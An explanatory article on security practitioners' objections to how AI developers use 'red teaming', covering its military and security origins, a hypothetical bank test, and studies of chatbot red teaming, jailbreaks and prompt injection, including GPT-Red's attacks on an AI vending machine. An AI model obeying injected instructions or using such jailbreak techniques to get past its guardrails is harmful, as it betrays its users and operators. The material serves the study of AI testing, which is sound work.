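# Security researchers' objections to how AI safety uses red teaming and threat modeling

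## Red teaming in information security and how the term reached AI

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, as a real enemy would, to test how well it resists. The term comes from military war games, and information security has used it for decades. AI researchers adopted it from about 2018, and it came to be used more loosely for most attempts to provoke an AI system into harmful, unwanted or insecure behaviour. They also adopted "threat modeling", the security practice of specifying what needs protection, from whom, and against which routes of attack. From 2023 on, security practitioners complained that both terms had lost their meaning in the move to AI, that the tests gave false assurance, and that AI developers had neglected decades of security methods. One reply is that generative models raise problems the older methods never had to handle.

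Information security, or cybersecurity, is the profession of protecting computers, networks and the organisations that run them from people who want to steal, spy or sabotage. Its members write secure software, watch networks for intruders, clean up after break-ins and are sometimes paid to break in themselves. They assume an opponent who thinks and adapts. They also share many written methods and resources, such as ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used.

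AI safety is younger than information security and harder to define. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the effort to make AI systems reliably achieve what their designers and users intend without causing unintended harm. The people who do this work are at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and many of them trained in machine learning. They worry about problems ranging from a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous medical advice to a future system that pursues goals nobody gave it. The camps overlap, and security professionals staff some AI red teams. Some of the sharpest critics of AI red teaming are safety engineers, who belong to an older tradition concerned with things like aircraft and nuclear plants.

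In engineering, safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security means keeping an adversary from harming the system. If a software error makes an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, deliver ten times the correct dose, that is a safety failure. If an outsider gets into the pump over the hospital network and copies patient records, that is a security failure, even though the patient is unhurt. An outsider who uses the same access to change the dose causes both kinds of failure. Safety engineers therefore look for hazards, which are conditions of a system that can lead to harm with or without an attacker, while security testers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use.

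Misuse of AI doesn't fit neatly under either security or safety. A person who asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour has not broken into anything, and a chatbot that answers may be working as designed. Brundage and colleagues placed such deliberate harm outside the AI safety literature of their day, which they saw as being about accidents, but AI developers now usually treat it as a safety issue.

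### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red and blue for opposing sides to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, when the red side modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency brought the practice to computers in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and similar groups in the 1990s were called "tiger teams".

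The military also kept another meaning of "red team", a group that challenges the assumptions behind a plan without breaking into anything. The US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach this practice. The term therefore already had two meanings when AI researchers adopted it, and critics who say its meaning has been lost do not all have the same one in mind.

In information security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The definition, taken from a 2022 government glossary, says the purpose is to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and "what works for the defenders". NIST's entry for *Red Team Blue Team Approach* calls the defenders a blue team, which must hold out against the mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic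 operating conditions and under agreed rules. By these definitions, a red team exercise is a contest that measures the defenders as well as the attackers.

That separates red teaming from two cheaper checks, vulnerability scans and penetration tests. A vulnerability scan is a program that compares an organisation's machines with a list of known weaknesses. It does not imitate an attacker, which is how WTOP (2026), a Washington news broadcaster, distinguishes red teams from scans and checklist audits. In a penetration test, skilled people use real attackers' methods to try to get past the security features of an application, system or network. But the test usually covers only one system and doesn't check whether anyone in the organisation would notice the attack. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's manual for red team tests of financial firms, says that penetration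 tests give a detailed picture of technical weaknesses. Its only criticism is that they do not simulate a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

Security practitioners have not always kept these terms distinct either. A 2019 glossary from the University at Albany defines red teaming as "any activities involving the simulation of adversary decisions or behaviors", provided that someone measures the results and uses them to improve defences. That definition would include a desk exercise. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) uses "threat-led penetration testing" for what the ECB calls red teaming. Critics who accuse AI developers of blurring a precise term therefore overstate how precise it was, although all of these usages involve an adversary.

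### One engagement, stage by stage

A hypothetical mid-sized European bank agrees to a test under the ECB's rules. A few managers, called the control team, know about the test, but the staff who monitor the network do not. The control team lists the functions whose failure would badly hurt the bank (the ECB considers ten at most adequate) and chooses payments and customer records. For each system that supports these functions, the team sets at least one "flag", a concrete goal the attackers must achieve. The flag for the payment system is to transfer one euro to a test account without any employee approving the transfer.

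The contract with the testers sets the rules of engagement. The testers may deceive staff by email and telephone, but they may not destroy equipment, threaten or bribe anyone, or touch systems outside the scope. One member of the control team is senior enough at the bank to stop an alarmed colleague from calling the police, and the control team can halt the test at any time.

The bank then has to choose which attackers the test will imitate. A separate firm spends four to six weeks studying who attacks similar banks, how those attackers work and what this bank leaves exposed. The ECB wants at least three scenarios that together cover leaked secrets, altered data and interrupted service. The scenarios have to follow what known attackers do, though one may anticipate techniques that nobody has seen yet. The bank's main scenario imitates a criminal gang that gets in through staff email, waits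 for weeks and then moves money.

The testers next do reconnaissance, gathering the information the gang would gather, mostly without contacting the bank. The bank's job adverts name the software it runs. A networking site lists forty people in the payments department, and an old data leak contains passwords for two of them.

The testers first send a forged supplier invoice to a dozen employees. One opens it, but a control on the laptop blocks the program inside. The testers then check their notes and find a forgotten login page for contractors, where one of the leaked passwords still works. This gives them access to one unimportant machine. Over the following weeks, they search it for stored passwords, try those on the next machine, and work their way towards the payment system. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary account on the internal network,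 and must log it. Active testing lasts at least twelve weeks, long enough for the testers to go through every phase of the attack.

Meanwhile the defenders work through the quarter as usual. In week four an analyst notices a 3 a.m. login, asks the account's owner about it, gets no answer and closes the ticket. In week nine a colleague sees the same account on a server that its owner has no reason to use, and blocks it. By then the testers have a second foothold, and they make the transfer in week eleven.

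Afterwards, the control team tells the defenders about the test. Each side writes a report, and the two sides then go through the attack together and rerun parts of it to see what the defenders could have caught, which is called purple teaming. The testers remove their tools, and the bank changes the stolen passwords. The bank also plans to close the contractor page, require a second approver for payments, and have someone telephone the owner of any account that logs in at night.

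Real engagements are messier. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a November 2024 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a simulated attack of about three months that a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The team sent tailored emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious programs, but a security control that the team had not known about stopped both. The team then got in through a web shell, a small program for running commands on a web server remotely. The web shell was probably left over from earlier security testing by an outside party. About two weeks later, the team had taken over a domain controller, a server that controls who can log in to which systems.

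CISA thought the entry point was too dangerous to leave open, so it reported it to the organisation during the test. The defenders took the website off the internet but left the server running, and took another week to declare an incident. They then did fairly well on the Linux machines, cutting the red team's access to four of them over several weeks, but left much of its presence on the Windows machines unchallenged. The red team reached several sensitive business systems but never found a way into the network that held the industrial equipment.

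A scanner could have found the unpatched service involved, but not that the organisation's own security staff had already reported the weakness, that leadership had given the repair a low priority, or that a week would pass between the first countermeasure and the declaration of an incident. In another advisory, CISA says its red team sets out to measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays on the network. Such findings about the organisation are the reason to pay for a red team, which costs much more than a scan.

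The imaginary bank now knows that at least one route to its payment system existed, what an attacker needed to use it, and how long staff took to notice. It does not know whether there were others. A failure to make the transfer would not have proved much, because, as the ECB points out, real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the legal and moral limits that bind testers. If the testers had been given a leg-up, such as a donated account, a successful transfer would show what an insider or a luckier gang could do, but not whether this gang could have got that far.

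Test results also go out of date. DORA requires designated financial firms to repeat such tests at least every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, and a bank changes a lot of software in that time. The ECB's tests therefore have no "pass or fail". At the end of a test, the authority overseeing it signs an attestation that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure.

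### How AI researchers took over the term

The people who brought the term "red teaming" into AI policy knew its security meaning. In February 2017 a two-day workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" brought AI safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike together with security specialists such as Ross Anderson of Cambridge. The workshop led to the 2018 report on malicious use of AI, two of whose 26 authors worked at Endgame, a security company.

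Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to adopt the best practices of computer security wherever they applied, and they listed red teaming first. They wrote that developers should use it extensively "to discover and fix potential security vulnerabilities and safety issues". Including "safety issues" broadens the term, since a safety issue need not involve an attacker. An appendix keeps closer to the security meaning, in which a red team attacks an organisation's systems and practices and a blue team may respond. There they describe red teaming as especially suitable for the use of AI in hacking and in defence against it, and for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs built to make a model err, such as a picture altered so that a classifier mistakes what it shows. They endorse red teaming of AI more broadly in only one clause.

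The same appendix lists open questions: whether a red team can find most of the serious vulnerabilities or the attack surface is too broad, who should run the exercise, what skills it takes to undermine an AI system, and how those skills should shape the threat model. Critics were raising much the same questions five years later.

Miles Brundage also led the second report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which is about how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. It defines a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technology, and adds that the work is often done by dedicated teams who try to think and act like an attacker. This definition is much broader than NIST's, which requires the team to emulate an attacker and includes a role for defenders. It also covers "flaws" as well as vulnerabilities,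 so misbehaviour counts whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The surrounding text is more careful than the definition, and treats a developer's organisation as a target along with its models. But definitions get quoted without their context, and this one reappears almost word for word, narrowed to AI systems, in the US executive order of October 2023 that Feffer and colleagues quote.

The purpose had also changed. The bank tests itself mainly to learn. In the 2020 report, a red team also serves as evidence for other people, because knowing that a laboratory has one can make its safety claims more credible, "at least to the extent that effective red teaming practices exist". The report describes existing approaches as insufficient for AI and best practices as immature, and says that few AI developers had any expertise in threat modeling or adversarial machine learning. A footnote warns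 that collaborating red teams could create a "false sense of security" if they all worked in the same way. Advocates of AI red teaming had thus published the worry about false assurance three years before the security critics took it up.

### The vocabulary of language models

Neither report was written with today's chatbots in mind. Most of the later argument concerns language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training lets them respond to a typed request, or prompt. A finished product also includes ordinary software around the model, often with access to files, email or the web, and any of these parts can have a weakness.

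Guardrails are the training or filtering that developers add to stop a model from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets around a model's guardrails, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it processes, against the interest of its user or operator. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's mail reads a stranger's message telling it to forward the person's bank statements, and forwards them.

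Prompt injection has an outside attacker and a victim, so security people recognise it at once. Jailbreaks are more awkward for them because the user is the attacker, often on an account he pays for, and the person at risk, if there is one, may never have used the system.

### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

Majumdar and colleagues recall that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had been in the military or cybersecurity. The argument over the term began within months of its release.

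- 2023: Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected to the way AI developers were using the borrowed terms. In August the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time, and in October the executive order wrote AI red teaming into US federal policy.
- January 2024: Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared six exercises with the research literature and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. To present red teaming as a cure for every risk, they argued, comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without protecting them.
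- January 2025: The ECB issued the present edition of its framework, with DORA's testing requirements built in. For European banks the security sense now had deadlines, mandatory documents and a minimum length.
- July 2025: Majumdar and colleagues complained that AI red teams probe single models and neglect the products, people and institutions around them. They appealed to the devil's-advocate sense of the term, and held that cybersecurity had itself narrowed red teaming to attack before AI developers did.
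- June 2026: WTOP explained red teaming to a general audience with NIST's security definition, and named AI safety as a field that increasingly uses it.

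## What AI developers came to call red teaming

In 2022 two AI companies published papers with "red teaming" in their titles. In both, red teaming meant trying to get a chatbot to produce offensive or otherwise harmful text, rather than trying to break into a system. The goal was to let the chatbot's developer deal with the problem before the public ran into it.

### Provoking chatbots, by machine and by hand

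Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to over 50,000 followers. The company admitted to a "critical oversight". In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that tests written by hand would keep missing such failures because they are expensive and therefore few. They had one language model write the test questions for another.

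A "red" model wrote a question, the target model answered it, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) labeled the answer as offensive or not. Both models used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly indicate a model's size. The researchers collected half a million questions by giving the red model the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and letting it continue the list. The target gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

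Only about 2.3% of these questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set that people were paid to write to provoke chatbots. So this part of the experiment mostly measured how the chatbot handled small talk. The researchers then trained the red model by trial and error, rewarding it for every offensive answer it drew from the chatbot, and its success rate rose above 40%. But the red model had settled on one trick, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Perez and colleagues also used the method to look for leaked training data and for real phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. They recommended it as a complement to manual testing and warned that a biased classifier could miss whole kinds of failure.

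*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, another AI developer, recruited 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Nearly all came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a set of five conversations paid between $7.50 and $9.50. The company instructed them to make the AI say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers thought "harmful" was too subjective to define, so they let the workers' choices determine what counted as harmful.

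Anthropic also used those choices to train a scoring model, which rates how harmless a reply is, and then used the scoring model to make safer chatbots. The paper's definition of red teaming includes this repair work as well as the probing.

The workers made 38,961 attacks on four kinds of chatbot in three sizes, and on average they reported success about 35% of the time. The main reported result is that larger chatbots trained with human feedback were harder to red team than smaller ones. But that trend appears only in the harmlessness scores, and those chatbots had been trained to do well on such scores. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size in the workers' own ratings.

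They also had three reviewers read each of 1,000 sampled conversations to check whether other people agreed that an attack had worked. Agreement between the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The highest figure was 0.55, which the researchers got by reducing the ratings to yes or no and leaving out the original worker. Success is easier to judge in the previous section's bank test, because the euro either arrives in the test account or doesn't.

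Coverage was uneven too. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few of them filled in templates ("tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y"), which let them earn more per hour. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character worked, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Ganguli and colleagues reported all of this themselves, and listed what counts as a successful attempt among the field's unsettled questions. They had consulted people in trust and safety, the profession that moderates content for internet companies, on how to design the task.

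### Fifty experts and GPT-4

OpenAI wanted testers with expertise that crowdworkers lack. It began recruiting in August 2022 and enlisted more than 50 experts, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, published with its release in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told the Financial Times (2023) that he had prompted GPT-4 to propose a substance that might work as a chemical weapon. With add-ons that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place to make it.

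The experts who worked on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and compared how long the research took. In some cases GPT-4 saved several hours. Cybersecurity specialists checked whether the model could find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. It could explain some weaknesses but was poor at building the attacks. Both groups were testing whether the model could help an attacker, which did not require attacking the model itself. One of the card's examples of bias came from a plain question about who was getting married, which OpenAI labelled "non-adversarial".

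OpenAI acknowledged that "red teaming" was a poor fit in the same system card that perhaps did the most to spread the looser usage. The card takes its definition from the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, but a footnote describes red teaming more narrowly, as probing "our organization's capabilities and resilience to attacks". The footnote distinguishes this from stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unknown failures by trying extreme or fringe inputs. OpenAI wrote that it was working towards clearer terms, "especially to avoid false assurances", but would call everything red teaming in the meantime for simplicity. In another footnote, it acknowledged that it had used the term somewhat differently from cybersecurity.

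OpenAI said the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks, and noted that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The choice of testers probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

### The executive order's definition

The US government then wrote the broad usage into policy. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (30 October 2023), defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Under this definition, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with AI developers, and dedicated teams "most often" carry it out using adversarial methods.

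The executive order's definition requires only a structured test that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities. The words "often" and "most often" make everything else optional, including adversarial methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* likewise notes that the definition is not limited to security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks.

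The definition is broad mainly because it covers "flaws and vulnerabilities". The order defines neither word and gives one list of examples for both: "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and potential risks from misuse. Only misuse implies a person with bad intentions. A program that ranks job applicants may discriminate against women without any attacker being involved, and the company that runs it may never notice. That flaw is serious and worth testing for, but an auditor using matched applications from men and women would find it sooner than someone acting as an attacker. "Limitations" is broader still. Read literally, it would mean that a test showing a chatbot is bad at long division counts as red teaming.

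The order was broader than developers' practice in one respect, because it defined an AI system as any software, hardware, application or tool that operates even partly using AI. That definition includes the login page, the database and everything else around a model, while the crowdworkers of 2022 could only talk to a chatbot.

Such a loose definition matters more in a government order than in a research paper, because the order directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for AI red teaming tests. An agency that read the definition literally could have accepted almost any organised test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 earlier orders and memoranda and did not mention red teaming. By then, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red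 teaming had defined the practice in almost the same words as the order.

### What a survey of the practice found

Feffer and colleagues tried to establish what people were doing when they said they were red teaming. They compared six exercises: DeepMind's on Gopher, OpenAI's on GPT-4, Microsoft's on its Bing chatbot, two by Anthropic on versions of its chatbot Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers by method and by the kind of risk examined.

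The aim was sometimes to find specific risks to national security, but more often to find "harmful" behaviour in general. Some early efforts called red teaming were open-ended experiments to find out what a model could do. Access and time depended on who was testing. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had only ordinary outside access to the models and spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts had fewer limits, and some got versions without guardrails. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. When a language model did the testing, the developers usually needed full access to the target model's parameters.

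People short of time reused whatever had quickly produced a harmful answer, so the harder risks could go untested. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a large crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time.

The research papers also made different assumptions about what an attacker can do. Many assumed an attacker who can only type prompts. Others assumed one who can tamper with the training data, or who has the computing power to search for a string of characters that defeats the guardrails. A model may resist the first kind of attacker well and fail immediately against the others, so a claim that it "passed red teaming" means little without a description of the attacker the testers assumed.

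Feffer and colleagues sorted the risks by whether people agree about them. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only risks on which reasonable people differ, such as hate speech or violent images. Another 19 covered only risks that they held nobody would accept in any context, such as leaked private data or help with phishing (sending forged messages to trick people). Fourteen papers covered both kinds and two covered neither. They concluded that the field spends too much effort on the disputed risks. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, since the testers at the imaginary bank needed a forged invoice and could properly have asked a chatbot to write it.

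Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" among other terms, and included papers on jailbreaks because the techniques seemed similar in spirit to red teaming. The 104 papers therefore include somewhat more work than researchers themselves call red teaming. The six exercises don't have this problem, though all the evidence on them comes from what the organisers chose to publish.

The developers differed in how much they published. In three of the six cases the public could see specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic's crowdworker study released its full set of attacks. None gave the complete cost. Every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which counts in the practice's favour. None led a developer to withhold the model, though six cases are too few to show much about developers' motives. Readers of the reports often could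 not tell whether the fixes had worked.

### A narrower habit and a wider one

By August 2024 the everyday meaning had narrowed. CSET (2024), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sent people to that year's DEF CON to see whether a consensus was forming. They reported that "AI red-teaming" had "widely become shorthand" for "prompt-based adversarial testing". In most of their conversations, people assumed that the tester types prompts into a language model. Attacks on the model itself and the software around it had become a separate category. CSET considered both kinds of testing important and held that neither can replace the other. Most visitors with a security background still took "red teaming" to mean breaking into networks. This evidence comes from talks and conversations at one conference, but DEF CON is a hackers' conference, where one would expect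 the older meaning to last longest.

OpenAI continued to describe its own red teaming broadly. The summary of Lama Ahmad's October talk at the company, *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), covers both harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, "under adversarial and normal use". In November, *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) credited the practice with discovering new risks, stress testing safeguards, helping to create new measurements, and enhancing public trust. Public trust is an odd item to include, because a test can raise it without finding anything. A red team also gives a bank's regulator some reassurance, but the testing rules exist partly to stop the bank from getting that reassurance through an easy test.

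### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since automated much of the work again, as Perez and colleagues had proposed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that earlier automated testers often repeated well-known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. The red model that kept generating questions about invisibility was repeating a known attack.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post of 15 July, introduced a model the company had trained specifically to attack other models. It learned against a group of defending models in the same training run. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each practice scenario came with a threat model stating what the attacker controlled (such as a web page banner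 or the body of an email) and what counted as a successful attack, which was more definite than anything crowdworkers had to work from in 2022.

OpenAI then ran its own comparison of GPT-Red with human testers, using a copy of a public prompt injection challenge with the older model GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

A smaller trial looked more like traditional security work. The firm Andon Labs had built an AI-run vending machine for use in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the machine to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses so they could be fixed. These goals resemble the "flags" in a bank's test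 because somebody wrote them down beforehand and anyone can check whether the attacker reached them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much one company now includes in red teaming. People inside and outside OpenAI looked by hand for gaps in the safeguards for this family of models. Automated searches for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the guardrails for many requests, used more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI also turned jailbreaks from its internal red teaming into a standing test for new models and planned to continue automated red teaming after release.

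In August OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the card. OpenAI counts a user's own attempt to override a product's rules as "direct" prompt injection, though others would call many such attempts jailbreaks. It counts instructions hidden in outside material as "indirect" prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) drew attention to the indirect attacks, of which 3.77% succeeded.

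Both figures are averages per attempt, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent 3.77% chance of success, someone who made fifty attempts would have about an 85% chance of getting through at least once. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because attacks probably succeed often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, although it measured success in scenarios it had held back from training. A low score against GPT-Red is therefore good evidence about similar attacks but weaker evidence about different ones.

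### The activities side by side

| Activity | Who tests | What they test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written questions (Perez and colleagues) | A language model, with a classifier as judge | A chatbot before release | The classifier labels the answer offensive |
| Paid provocation (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 crowdworkers | Four kinds of chatbot in three sizes | The worker's own rating, or a low harmlessness score |
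| Expert probing of GPT-4 (OpenAI) | More than 50 specialists | Early versions, and versions with unfinished safeguards | No common criterion; each expert judges what is dangerous |
| Automated prompt search (papers in Feffer and colleagues) | A program that keeps altering a prompt | A model and its filters | A forbidden output gets through |
| Attacks on a model's components (papers in Feffer and colleagues) | Researchers, some with access to the model's internals or training data | The training process, outside connections or weak languages | The model misbehaves in the way the attacker intended |
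| Search for universal jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Automated attackers | The safeguards of GPT-5.6 | One method defeats the guardrails for many requests |
| Prompt injection by GPT-Red (OpenAI) | A model trained to attack | Models at work on emails, files and web pages | The attack meets the goal set for that scenario |
| The vending machine trial (OpenAI) | GPT-Red, after practice on a simulated copy | A working product | A changed price, a bad purchase, a cancelled order |

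## The objection that there is no adversary and no defender

On 7 March 2023, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4, Heidy Khlaaf of the New York security firm Trail of Bits objected in print to what AI developers were calling red teaming. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the subject only about two paragraphs. The rest of the paper is about assessing the risks of AI systems, and includes a related objection to threat modeling and a proposal that developers state the conditions in which a system should work. Her argument about red teaming has four steps:

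1. In cybersecurity, a red team exercise stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond.
2. People who probe a language model for harmful outputs, and retrain it later on what they found, do not test that. They explore what harm the model could do to others.
3. The name "red teaming" implies a standard of rigour that these developers did not meet.
4. Using the name can therefore mislead people about what a model has proved able to withstand, and give them a false sense of safety.

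Khlaaf, whose background is in safety engineering, regarded the probing as safety work under a security name. She did not call it worthless, but thought the developers probably meant "boundary or stress testing". In ordinary software, someone testing a form that accepts ages from 18 to 120 might enter 17, 121, a negative number or nothing to find out where the program breaks, without having to imagine an adversary. Khlaaf denied that the correction was pedantic, because developers who know the right name for a technique can find existing methods for it.

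Khlaaf's examples were the 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues and by Ganguli and colleagues. Her description fits the first well, since the chatbot at first mostly answered harmless questions that a program had written. It fits the second less well. She wrote that such work does not measure how ready a model is to resist hostile input, but Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked on purpose, and the researchers compared how well different models resisted. Her main point still holds, because they did not test an organisation. "Boundary testing" is also an imperfect name, because a chatbot accepts any text and has no stated range with edges to test.

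The paper says only that misused terms "can mislead". In a Twitter thread three days later, Khlaaf (2023) called the co-opting of established terms "rampant" and said it led to misleading claims and provided only "a veneer of safety".

Khlaaf knew the opposing view well, having co-written, with many others, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report from which OpenAI took its broad definition of red teaming. Her employer, Trail of Bits, also had a commercial interest in her argument. Its *We need a new way to measure AI security* announced a new practice for assessing AI systems, presented her paper as the framework, and invited organisations to get in touch. Neither fact makes her argument wrong, and a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published that month, drew nearly the same distinction between red teaming and boundary testing and gave the same reason.

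### Cattell's missing adversary

Sven Cattell organised the Generative Red Team, the public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023, and said a year later that he had given it the wrong name. *"Secure AI" is 20 years old* (2024) is the abstract of the keynote that opened the security conference BSides Las Vegas on 6 August, and tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* lists him as the speaker. In the abstract, Cattell criticises a new wave of "AI red teamers" who don't know the history of their field, in which the first documented vulnerability of a machine learning model dates from 2004. Some of them protect brands by making it harder to get bad output from language models, and others test for bias. He writes that neither activity is really red teaming, "as there isn't an adversary", and includes himself among the people who abuse the term.

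Three days later he helped open the next edition at DEF CON, which AI Village's *2024 Talks* (2024) lists as "Generative Red Team 2", a name he had criticized.

Khlaaf objected that there was no defender whose performance was measured. Cattell objected that there was no attacker, which is a separate objection because an exercise could have either one without the other. He is right about bias testing, because a program can rank women's job applications lower without anyone intending it. He is less convincing on brand protection. The hostile users who provoked Microsoft's Tay were adversaries in the ordinary sense, and they damaged Microsoft's reputation. But a company that checks whether its chatbot swears at polite customers has no adversary in mind. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* likewise says that the purpose varies with the tester, and that commercial developers may care mainly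 about product safety, from preventing false outputs to complying with regulations.

In an article after the 2023 event, CSET called the use of "AI red-teaming" for all kinds of AI testing "often misleading". Thousands of people had signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET agreed with unnamed experts that such "prompt hacking" was closer to boundary or stress testing than to traditional red teaming.

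Khlaaf wanted developers to rename the activity, while CSET wanted to keep the name and bring security back into the activity. Attackers can steal a model, or use a third-party plugin to extract data that the model can reach, and prompting alone may test neither. CSET pointed out that some companies already did more. Google's red team practised stealing models and planting backdoors, which make a model misbehave when given a particular word or input. NVIDIA's red team covered the whole process of developing a model. CSET also welcomed the publicity around prompting contests, because they can teach the public why AI systems need testing.

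### Definitions from security practitioners

Security testers do not agree on a definition of red teaming that AI developers could have copied. Miessler writes in *Security Assessment Types* that a red team service should always have organisational independence, coordination with the defenders, continuous operation, imitation of an adversary, and a measure of its effectiveness. The European bank's test would not meet the continuity requirement, because it lasts some months and recurs about every three years. But in *The Difference Between a Penetration Test and a Red Team Engagement*, Miessler asks for a "long-term or continuous" campaign, which the bank's test would satisfy.

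*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls adversary emulation "the defining feature of red-teaming" and treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the security practice. It argues that real attackers take the easiest way in, so a team that tests only the model does not imitate them properly, and neither does a security team that tests only the surrounding software.

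Stephens, who founded a security consultancy, is stricter about the target in *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*. He defines AI red teaming as attacking applications that contain AI to find security weaknesses. That excludes jailbreaks, tests of whether a model will "say bad things", and hacking by unattended programs. He writes that the experts "all seem to agree" on this definition, but he cites only one, known as Rez0, and his earlier poll on X showed mostly confusion.

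Stephens's definition includes an adversary but no defenders. He says the work looks much like traditional application security testing, which by the usual distinction makes it a penetration test rather than red teaming. So although Stephens is a security practitioner correcting how the AI field uses the term, his definition would also fail Khlaaf's condition.

In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, Matteo defends the AI field's use of the term "red teaming". He has built automated tools at the testing company Giskard, which he says "happily marketed" them as red teaming. He thinks security people have little ground to complain about the word, because they borrowed it from the military and adapted it themselves. He objects when someone runs a set of hostile prompts, puts the answers in a nice report and calls that red teaming. He compares this to running a vulnerability scanner,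 which is cheap and useful as a first step. The hard part is to study a particular system and its users and imagine failures that aren't on any checklist.

Majumdar and colleagues make a similar division. They think a framework such as ATT&CK could organise and automate much of what people now call AI red teaming, and they reserve the term "true red teaming" for work that requires "an alchemist mindset".

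### Five cases

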